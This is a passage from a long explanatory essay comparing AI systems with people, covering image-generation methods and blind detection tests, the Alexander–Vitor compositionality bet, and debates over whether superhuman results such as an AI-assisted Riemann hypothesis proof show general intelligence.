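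Experience may explain some of the networks' advantage over people. The network with an AUC of 0.97 trained on about 1.8 million photographs, Korot and colleagues' network (0.93) on about 174,000, and Delavari and colleagues' (0.73 at best) on about 3,300. The networks and test photographs also differed, but more training data probably helped a great deal. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 1.8 million photographs, with feedback, would need more than 600 eight-hour days. Nobody knows whether that much practice would make a person as good as the network.

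If a defender of the argument counted the training photographs as equipment too, a radiologist's years of practice would also be equipment, and the distinction between equipment and intelligence would lose most of its meaning. The claim that people could follow any explanation is easier to test, and the evidence so far is mixed. People did learn something from the differences that researchers found with the help of a network, but researchers have not yet found a teachable explanation of how machines identify race in X-rays.

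## Generated images compared with human image-making

An image generator can make a picture in a few seconds that would take a person days to draw with a pencil. Generated pictures are harder to score than answers about a retina or a face, because there is no single correct picture of a castle at sunset. Researchers have mostly tested whether viewers can tell generated pictures from photographs and paintings, but these tests don't measure whether a picture is interesting or suits its purpose.

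### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns from pictures with captions. The training software represents each picture as a long list of numbers, $x_0$, on a scale from −1 for dark to 1 for bright. It picks a noise level $t$, draws a list of random numbers $\varepsilon$ from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and mixes the two:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

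The value $\bar\alpha_t$ controls the mixture. It is close to 1 at the lowest noise levels, where the picture is almost intact, and close to 0 at the highest, where the picture is almost gone.

A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption $c$, and predicts the noise. Training lowers the loss, which is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right].$$

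Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pictures, noise levels and draws of noise. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and noise of −0.5, at a noise level where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, its noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.34. If the network predicts noise of −0.4, the error is 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the loss.

To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, $\hat\varepsilon$, and rearranging the first formula gives an estimate of the clean picture:

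$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

For the pixel above, the estimate is 0.725. The software then mixes this estimate with a smaller amount of the predicted noise to produce a slightly cleaner picture. It repeats the calculation, often for a few dozen steps. Some versions also add a little new noise at each step.

Image generation takes many small steps because a network trained to minimise squared error predicts an average. Pure noise is compatible with every picture that fits the prompt "a red cup", so the network's first estimate is the average of those pictures, a reddish blur. Each step rules out some of them, which makes the next estimate sharper. Large shapes settle before details.

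The prompt affects the picture through the network's attention layers, which let each part of the picture draw on the words. Many generators strengthen the effect by predicting the noise twice, with the prompt and with an empty one ($\varnothing$), and exaggerating the difference:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\left[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right].$$

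If the two predictions for a pixel are 0.10 and 0.14 and $w$ is 5, the software uses 0.30. A larger $w$ makes pictures match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety.

Newer generators work differently. OpenAI described GPT-4o's 2025 image generator as autoregressive, meaning that it predicts a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that reasons about the prompt, searches the web and can make several pictures from one request. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*, the system can also check its own output.

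### How a person draws

A person who draws from imagination usually starts with a mental image, though it may be vague. Some professional artists report having none. Many people who ride a bicycle can't draw one from memory with the frame and chain in the right places, because recognising a bicycle takes much less information than drawing one.

Skilled artists make up for this by planning. An illustrator may make several thumbnail sketches to choose a viewpoint, look up what a saddle looks like, and draw light construction lines before any detail. The artist then has to draw each line where they want it, which takes years of practice. Finally, the artist looks at the result and changes it. X-rays of old paintings often show arms and heads that the painter moved.

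People and diffusion models both tend to settle large shapes before details. But a basic diffusion model removes noise on a schedule fixed in advance, and no step checks whether, for example, a guitar in the picture could be played. An artist can notice halfway through that the composition doesn't work and start again. A generator that inspects its own output and tries again comes closer to how an artist revises.

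### Speed, detail and range of styles

No unaided person can turn a description into a picture with photographic detail in seconds. Photorealist painters can achieve the detail, but they typically work from photographs and spend weeks or months on a canvas. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the fastest model takes six seconds at low quality, and that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. Matching that output would take 100 million illustrators, each working 40 hours a week and finishing a picture every hour.

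Generators also have the advantage of working in a wider range of styles. A good copyist may master the styles of several painters, but nobody can work convincingly in hundreds, from woodcut to anime. A generator can attempt any style that appears often enough in its training pictures, although experts on a style may think less of the imitation than the general public does.

Skilled people now outperform image generators at fewer things. In 2024 the usual examples were hands, lettering and crowded scenes. OpenAI says Images 2.0 greatly improved dense text. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that the newer model better preserves the people and objects in reference photographs and edits more reliably over several rounds. These are a seller's claims, not comparisons with artists, but they make lettering and consistency risky examples of a lasting human advantage.

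Some advantages of human painters don't depend on the version of the generator. A painter produces an object with raised brushstrokes and a definite size, whereas a generator produces a file. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, made this point in 2024 about a test that showed paintings on a screen. They also argued that generators repeat what an artist like Van Gogh noticed about nineteenth-century France and would not find a new way to paint a shopping mall. This second argument is plausible, but it is an opinion about older systems, and nobody in the discussion proposed a way to measure it.

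### Blind tests of generated pictures

In a blind test, people see pictures without labels and say which are generated. Two studies of faces made such tests well known. In 2022, Nightingale and Farid reported that people could not tell synthetic faces from real ones and found the synthetic faces more trustworthy. In 2023, Miller and colleagues reported that people judged some generated faces, especially White ones, to be human more often than they did real faces. Both studies used faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older method in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to detect them.

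Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* describes Alexander's test, which mixed generated pictures with human-made paintings and digital art in similar styles. In the same year, Microsoft ran an online quiz on a wide range of pictures, including portraits and landscapes. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analyses a week of its results. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of the period, which used pictures of people, from close-up portraits to candid groups.

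Later tests used narrower sets of images. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult pictures from the generator Midjourney. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, used GPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 to recreate real portraits. *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* tested whether reviewers with PhDs could spot laboratory images forged with ChatGPT Images 2.0.

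| Test | Pictures | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | 50 artworks | 11,000 | 60.6% |
| Roca and colleagues | About 1,050, of many kinds | 12,500 | 62% |
| Kamali and colleagues, main phase | 599, of people | 37,568 | 76% on generated pictures, 74% on photographs |
| Pavão | 120 difficult cases | 165 | 54% |
| Kim and Kim | 210 portraits | 1,664 | 85.2% |
| *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* | 104 laboratory images | 24 | 50.5% |

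These scores don't form a trend over time, because the researchers chose their pictures so differently. Alexander discarded generated art with garbled text or deformed hands, while Pavão chose to keep the hard cases. Kamali and colleagues made more than 3,000 pictures, kept the 450 most convincing, and then excluded any picture that over 90% of people got right from the analysis.

Kamali and colleagues also measured the effect of this selection. They generated 482 more pictures from the prompts for 39 of their chosen ones, without picking the best. The chosen pictures were harder to detect than 84% of the new ones. A test of hand-picked pictures therefore measures the skill and effort of the person choosing them as well as the generator.

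Images from newer generators aren't always harder for people to identify. In the Microsoft quiz, people correctly identified fewer than half of the old GAN faces but found pictures from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney easier. Roca and colleagues suggest that people had learned to recognise the polished look of the famous generators. This may also explain the high score in Kim and Kim's test, where people who relied on skin texture or a painting-like appearance did better than others.

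The 62% score in the Microsoft quiz is lower than someone would have got by always answering "AI", since about 67% of the pictures that people saw were generated. The published counts imply that people were right on 63% of the generated pictures and 59% of the photographs. The three pictures that people got wrong most often were all real. A photograph of American troops in Afghanistan had unusual light and a helicopter's blades frozen in mid-turn, and only 12.6% of people recognised it as genuine.

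Accuracy also depends on viewing conditions and on the viewer. Kamali and colleagues varied the display time at random, and accuracy on generated pictures rose from 72% after one second to 82% after 20. In the portrait test, people on computers scored 3.65 percentage points higher than people on phones. Professional artists scored 66% on Alexander's test, and those who also hated AI art scored 68%. Five people got 49 of the 50 right, which luck can't explain, though some of them may have known the paintings. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that 283 people with an exceptional memory for faces detected GAN faces better than 381 ordinary viewers.

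People's confidence is only a partial guide to how well they spot generated content. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, describes earlier research in which people were much worse at this than they believed. But among Kim and Kim's phone users, more confident people tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.41. These findings are compatible if most people overestimate their accuracy but the more accurate ones are still more confident.

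Some machines now detect generated portraits better than people do. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 models 198 of the same portraits people judged. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties and 65.9% for people in their sixties. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 generated portraits but called 22.7% of the real photographs AI, which lowered its overall score to 88.6%. People's errors were split almost evenly between missing generated portraits and calling real photographs AI. The machines' advantage doesn't extend to every kind of picture, since the best commercial detector had an AUC of only 0.790 on the forged laboratory images.

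### Indistinguishable pictures and better pictures

When viewers score 50%, they can't separate the generated portraits from the photographs, and their $d'$ is about zero. The resemblance is mutual, so this score doesn't show that either group is better. Generated portraits that perfectly imitate mediocre photographs are also mediocre.

Some of the laboratory images were western blots, which show whether a sample contains a particular protein. The 24 reviewers averaged 50.5%, with a margin of error of about three points, so as a group they had little or no ability to spot the forgeries. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* cites a similar survey in which 250 scientists scored between 40% and 51% on microscope images. A forged blot is worthless even if nobody can detect it, because no experiment produced it.

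Scores below 50% don't show superiority either. If people call generated faces human more often than real ones, the generated faces match their idea of a typical face better than real faces do. This result reflects viewers' expectations, as does the mistake about the helicopter photograph.

People mistook the average AI picture in Alexander's test for human work 40% of the time. He concludes that AI artists easily pass a 30% threshold that he attributes to Alan Turing. Turing's figure came from a prediction about conversations in which the judge could ask questions for five minutes. Viewers of a picture can't test the artist by requesting another one, so the art test is much easier to pass.

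Preference tests come closer to measuring quality, because people choose the picture they like best without knowing who made it. Alexander asked people for their favourite, and the two most popular pictures were AI-generated, as were six of the top ten. Even among the 1,278 people who said they loathed AI art, the top two were AI-generated. This shows that people can dislike the AI label without disliking the pictures.

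The top ten favourites in Alexander's test don't show that people preferred AI art overall. According to his list of sources, 26 of the 50 pictures were AI, so a random top ten would contain about five AI pictures on average, and six or more about 42% of the time. Most of the favourites were also Impressionist, and only one Impressionist picture in the set was by a human. With the Impressionist pictures excluded, six of the top ten were by humans.

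A stronger test would give artists and a generator the same brief and have people who need such a picture choose between the results. Even then, a win would apply only to that audience and purpose, and it would not show that the chosen picture was accurate. Readers may prefer the more dramatic of two anatomical drawings even if it shows a muscle in the wrong place.

### The bet on compositional prompts

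A generated picture can also fail to match its prompt. DALL-E 2 was bad at compositionality, which means combining the parts of a description correctly. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it, the program produced most of the shapes and colours but combined them wrongly. Alexander wrote in 2022 that a slightly better language model would probably solve most such problems within months.

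Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of current AI methods, had stressed how hard compositionality was for both language and image models. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recalls that Marcus had earlier taken a language model's failure at simple addition as a reason to invest in different approaches. A reader called Vitor argued that getting such scenes right requires an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building general AI.

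Alexander and Vitor bet $100 in June 2022. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available generator five prompts and make ten pictures for each:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
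- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail.

| Date | Generator | Prompts correct | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 | Staff of the data-labelling company Surge |
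| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Staff of Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander |

Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* claimed victory based on the first Imagen result. Imagen would not generate people, so robots replaced them. Readers objected that the pictures weren't quite right. Surge's staff agreed, finding that the bell looked more like a globe and the basketball was more orange than red, and Alexander withdrew his claim of victory. In 2025, the writer Gwern, the agreed judge, confirmed Alexander's win.

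The terms of the bet were generous to Alexander. If a generator gets a prompt right only one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in ten pictures is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. With five such prompts, Alexander would win the bet about 77% of the time. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, getting all five prompts right on the first attempt.

The result refutes the prediction that AI would be unable to generate these scenes until researchers had something close to general AI. It is weaker evidence for Alexander's explanation that ordinary scaling was enough. GPT-4o's image generator worked differently from DALL-E 2's diffusion model, so some or all of the improvement could have come from the new method. The five prompts had also been public for three years, so new ones would have been a better test of general ability.

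Alexander tried a harder prompt, asking GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. The image was slightly wrong, though a careful person could include everything on the list. Alexander compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected systems to overcome it by drawing in stages and checking the prompt. The thinking mode that OpenAI added in April 2026 is a step toward this.

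Alexander and Vitor disagree more deeply about what success would mean. Alexander holds that understanding is just pattern-matching with deep enough patterns, so a system that handles the patterns people can handle understands as they do. Vitor could accept the result but reply that the scenes did not require a world model. The bet can't show which view is right, because a correct picture of a fox wearing lipstick is consistent with both.

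### Whether making a picture shows understanding

A camera can take an accurate picture of a bicycle without understanding how it works. When a person draws one from memory with the chain running to the back wheel, we reasonably infer that the person knows how a bicycle works. An image generator is harder to judge because, unlike a camera or a cyclist, it learned from pictures. It could have learned how bicycles look without learning what the chain does.

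*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by Peter West and colleagues, turned this suspicion into a hypothesis. For people, producing something good is usually harder than understanding it, and almost anyone who can write a decent story can answer questions about it. If $g$ is a score for generation and $u$ a score for understanding on the same task, the hypothesis is

$$g_{\text{model}}=g_{\text{human}}\;\Rightarrow\;u_{\text{human}}-u_{\text{model}}>\epsilon,$$

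where $\epsilon$ is a margin large enough to matter. In words, a model that produces work as good as a person's will understand it less well than that person would.

West and colleagues tested models' understanding in two ways. In the selective test, the model was given a task it could also do by generating an answer, but had to choose the right answer from several candidates, such as the image that matched a description. In the interrogative test, the model answered questions about the content of a finished work. In both language and images, models often matched or beat people at generation but fell short of them at understanding.

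The image half of this evidence has a serious weakness, because one program made the pictures and a different one answered questions about them. The

second program's errors are not evidence about the first. The result showed that image generation was ahead of image interpretation in 2023, but not that a single system could make images better than it could interpret them.

Later tests don't settle the matter either. *Blind spots in artificial intelligence systems* tested ChatGPT-4 on sixteen AI-generated medical pictures, and it recognised only three as AI-generated. The sample is tiny and the model is old. More importantly, knowing where a picture came from is different from understanding what it shows. A doctor can explain an anatomical drawing without knowing that a program made it. GPT-5.6 Sol's high score on portraits, many of them made by another OpenAI model, is evidence of progress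 at detection, but it doesn't measure understanding either.

The children's puzzles in BabyVision gave the opposite result. The image generators couldn't draw the path through any of the mazes, while Gemini 3 Pro solved some mazes in words. These were again different programs, but the comparison shows that generating images isn't always easier for machines than interpreting them. Generation was harder in these mazes, where only one line was correct, than in tasks where many different pictures would satisfy the viewer, and only in those tasks was it easier than interpretation.

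Mistakes in otherwise convincing pictures are more informative. Kamali and colleagues sorted the flaws in 218 hard-to-detect pictures into types. The most common type, functional flaws such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merged into a jacket, appeared in 58.7% of the pictures. The generators had learned the appearance of a guitar better than the fact that its strings must be tight. Viewers seldom noticed functional flaws, which came up in only 21% of their comments, compared with 61% for faulty anatomy. A picture can therefore score well in a blind test and still show a lack of understanding.

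An artist who helped Alexander try out the art test described the same weakness in a picture of an ancient gate. Its ornaments looked rich but made no sense, whereas human artists usually leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be. The generators in both cases date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer such errors.

A picture is good evidence of understanding when small changes to the request lead to the right changes in the picture. A system that moves the lipstick from the fox to the astronaut when the request changes that detail has represented who is wearing it, at least well enough to draw it. To test whether a system knows how objects work, a researcher could ask it for the same guitar with one string broken, or for a bicycle with its chain removed, then show the picture to a fresh copy of the system and ask whether the object would work. The test requires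 a system that can both draw and interpret pictures, as systems that check their own output now can.

### A pencil, a camera or a studio

Most claims about superhuman image-making depend mainly on which human the generator is compared with. A current generator almost always beats a person with a pencil on speed, detail and colour. DALL-E 2's Expert grade on the Google DeepMind scale was based on the same comparison. This comparison shows how far the technology exceeds drawing by hand, but cameras exceed it too, and people don't call them superhuman artists.

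The realism of generated images should be compared with that of photographs, not just images people make by hand. A person with a phone can take a fully realistic picture in a fraction of a second, so realism alone can't be superhuman. An image generator's advantage is that it can show a place that doesn't exist or an event that never happened. But a news photograph is valuable because it records an event that did happen, which a generated image can't do, however realistic it is.

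Most pictures that people pay for, such as book covers and advertisements, are made to order, and for these the fair comparison is with a professional or studio using its normal tools and a stated budget. Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about which pictures to compare. One asked whether the average AI picture should be compared with a three-year-old's scribbles, since critics objected to comparing only the best. Another proposed comparing random samples from artists known to be skilled with random samples from generators, with no human selecting the generated images. The second proposal is fairer to artists, but it removes selection, which both sides use in practice, since artists also discard their failures.

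It makes more sense to allow selection and count the time it takes. Both sides would get the same brief and submit one picture, and the time someone spends writing prompts and sorting through results would count toward the generator's time limit. A complete claim might be that a system does better than professional illustrators at magazine covers when art editors judge the work blind, with one revision allowed and a limit of two hours.

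If the time limit were one minute, the machine would win by default because no studio could deliver anything. In two weeks, a studio could research the subject, photograph models and paint over the photographs. It could also use a generator itself, as many studios now would, so the contest would be between a casual user and a team of professionals, both using generators.

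## What superhuman abilities show about general intelligence

Days after Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, said that superintelligence was arriving. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and former colleague of Wang's, joked that an AI that still can't drive would be an odd sort of superintelligence. Imperatrice (2026) reports both remarks in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*.

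Wang went from one astonishing result to intelligence in general. A more careful version of the argument starts from many results:

1. AI systems do better than most people at many different tasks.
2. Their success on tests carries over to problems outside the tests.
3. Success across such a range is good evidence of intelligence, however the system achieves it.
4. People have general intelligence, so a system that matches or beats them across such a range has it too.

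If all this is right, current systems have general intelligence or are close to it. Few people still dispute that machines beat most people at many tasks. Critics of benchmarks, such as Gary Marcus, doubt that high scores carry over beyond the tests. Several philosophers deny that success is good evidence of intelligence when we know a machine produced it. LeCun and his co-authors deny that human intelligence is general, and others say there is no single human level to match.

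### The case that general intelligence is already here

In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defend the conclusion outright. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They look for breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within each). A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but has no breadth, so it doesn't qualify.

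Erika Johnson, in a summary for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that they use:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels. In a 2025 Turing test, for example, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. General intelligence doesn't require the superhuman level, because very few people would reach it and we still consider the rest generally intelligent. On this view, superhuman skill is additional evidence, but competence at nearly everything matters more.

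Chen and colleagues also answer the usual objections. Models seldom act unless someone gives them a task, but they argue that the Oracle of Delphi only answered questions and could still count as intelligent. Models have no bodies, but they note that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, which did not make him less intelligent. Models need far more data than children do, but they reply that a chess player who took ten years to become a master is as good as one who took one year.

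The chess comparison is the least convincing of these answers. The two players are equally good at chess, but if both took up a new game, we would expect the faster learner to do better. General intelligence includes coping with new things, so learning speed is relevant evidence.

Philosophers found other gaps, many of them in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric to require the human ability to control a body. Will Conner argued that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations and adapting to reach them. The Oracle example assumes this is wrong without showing it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general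 intelligence".

The starting definition is also ambiguous, because "a human" can mean one ordinary person or any human at all. The first reading requires a system to be fairly good at most things, while the second requires it to match chemists at chemistry and poets at poetry. Chen and colleagues clearly intend something nearer the first, since they say that no individual can do everything. Many people who deny that AGI has arrived have the second in mind.

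### Whether success on tests carries over

In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues mistake benchmark scores for flexible ability. Developers train models on material that closely resembles the tests, and a program can pass a Turing test by exploiting gullible judges, as the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly did. The paper also cites medical tests on which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions.

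Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms earn meaningful returns from it. The first is a forecast, and both depend on how quickly firms reorganise their work as well as on what the models can do. Even a very capable model wouldn't raise productivity much if it couldn't access the company's files.

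François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, argued in 2019 that a benchmark measures skill, and that enough training data can make a system skilled at a task without giving it any general ability to reason. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which summarises his argument, also finds it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using psychologists' research on it.

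That research helps to explain why people expect scores to carry over. Among people, scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two tests have a correlation of $r$, and someone scores $z_1$ standard deviations above average on one of them. In the simplest model, the best guess for the other score is

$$\hat z_2=r\,z_1.$$

If $r$ is 0.5 and a person is two standard deviations above average in mathematics, we should expect them to be about one standard deviation above average in, say, verbal reasoning. But $r$ comes from testing people and may be quite different for models. A law graduate who does well on the bar exam can probably also read a contract, because both depend on the same years of study, but a model may have done well because it had trained on thousands of similar questions.

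The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* mainly argues that AI systems can be excellent at some problems and surprisingly bad at others that look much the same, whereas in people one skill often predicts similar skills. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190 whatever size the kiwis are, but irrelevant remarks like this made several models much less accurate.

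Those models are old by the standards of late 2026, and specific failures like this tend not to last, as the children's visual puzzles showed. The reasoning about $r$ doesn't depend on these failures. Until researchers measure how strongly one ability predicts another in a given type of model, a list of superhuman scores shows only that the model is good at the listed tasks and close variations of them.

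### Whether it matters how a system gets its answers

Other critics would still object even if the scores carried over perfectly. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) says that Chen and colleagues are wrong to treat people and language models as comparable black boxes, to be judged by their outputs. We don't fully know how the human mind works, and our concept of intelligence comes from it. But people built language models and know that they work by predicting the next token. Vannacci argues that this principle is enough to explain the models' output without adding intelligence to the explanation. To establish general intelligence, we would need behaviour that the known mechanism can't explain.

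No program seems able to meet this standard, because everything a computer does results from its mechanism. Yet Vannacci accepts that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle. If neuroscientists one day explained all human speech in terms of nerve cells, Vannacci's reasoning would also imply that people don't need intelligence to speak.

Saying that a model "predicts the next token" also doesn't explain how it finds the right token when the text is a new proof, which is what we most want to know. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that researchers have built capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

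The philosopher Tim Maudlin has a better argument for looking past the output. In principle, an enormous look-up table could store a sensible reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call it intelligent. Behaviour is therefore evidence of intelligence, not intelligence itself, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else we know. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but we should look harder if we know that many people are making convincing imitations.

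The look-up table refutes a purely behavioural definition, but real systems aren't look-up tables. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ different texts 100 tokens long, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Maudlin knows such a table is impractical and says this doesn't affect the conceptual point. But the example also depends on somebody having known all the right replies and put them in the table, so the intelligence was theirs. Nobody could have stored the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Claude, because nobody had it.

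Quattrociocchi and colleagues use pigeons to make a similar argument. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them. But this doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent experiment, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did, but on different grounds. When there was little evidence, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

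The result about news sources matters in practice because a system that doesn't respond to weak evidence will go wrong on hard cases, even if it agrees with people on easy ones. That is a reason to test hard cases, but it doesn't show that a system has to think the way people do.

A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* objects to the resources that models use. The reader likens comparing a model with a person to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. Perhaps we should compare a machine with a person who needs the same energy and space, which would be a fair test of efficiency. The objection resembles the argument that machines are superhuman only in their equipment. But a cannonball also differs from a bird in that it can't change direction to suit new conditions. Tests on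 new problems can show whether a machine can adapt, however much energy it uses.

### The superhuman tier after the Riemann hypothesis

When Chen and colleagues wrote in February 2026, revolutionary discovery was the only tier models hadn't reached. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in May OpenAI announced AI's first solution to a fairly famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a "Millennium" problem about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. In October it released 706 significant results at once. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

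Few people had predicted the proof. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected one in about 2035. In August, TechSpot quoted the mathematician James Maynard as saying that the approaches Claude had tried by then offered no path to the hypothesis itself. He may well have been right about those approaches, since the proof used a different one.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces part of Alpöge's letter about the work. The work began with Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. His argument relies on functions that equal zero several times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge thought of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them. Claude then suggested a chain of operations called theta lifts, each imitating one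 repetition of the zero. Studying the primes up to $X$ takes a chain of about $\sqrt X$ links, or about 1,000 for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this detail to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

The proof answers some earlier objections, at least for mathematics. Claude can't have memorised it or trained on the answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had dismissed AI's solutions to some of Erdős's problems as recombinations of known techniques, and noted that some of those problems were merely obscure. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and experts had worked on it since 1859. The proof does build on known techniques, as does most human mathematics.

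The machine's share of the achievement is harder to determine. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have solved the problem alone and that a gifted mathematician guided the process throughout. Alpöge confirms the guidance in his letter but also says that Claude was far ahead by the end. Nobody has tested what either would have achieved without the other, so strictly speaking the superhuman performer was a person working with a model. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI. It is unfinished and has known problems, but if it eventually holds up, it will show that unaided people could solve the problem.

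The mathematics that followed makes human guidance look less essential. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports a steady stream of solved conjectures about combinations and arrangements. Some came from a 16-year-old school student running her own AI software on a laptop. Anthropic and then OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of a statement called VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For the grid

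$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}$$

the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. Short calculations exist for the determinants of large grids. The new proofs establish that none exists for permanents, because the number of additions and multiplications grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. VentureBeat nevertheless says that people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and work out what the results mean.

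Whether any of this is revolutionary depends partly on what people can learn from it. Mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so confirming it changed little. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said in March that people prize such problems because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to understand a proof, share it and gain insight from it, and that they can't do this with 17 million lines of computer code. Marcus likewise points out that the proof would fill 250,000 pages and that people have so far learned no general lessons from it.

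The complaint about length is already out of date, because a version of 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, appeared five days after the announcement. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports checks that confirmed it. Even the short version is written for a computer, so De Toffoli and Duede's objection still applies to it. But Alpöge's letter describes ideas that specialists can follow, and mathematicians usually need time to digest a long proof. The result clearly reaches the superhuman tier in difficulty, but it is too early to say whether it changes mathematics enough to count as revolutionary.

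General intelligence also requires breadth, for which the proof is much weaker evidence. Marcus stresses that the work relied on the proof checker Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had already translated into Lean. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Williams says models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

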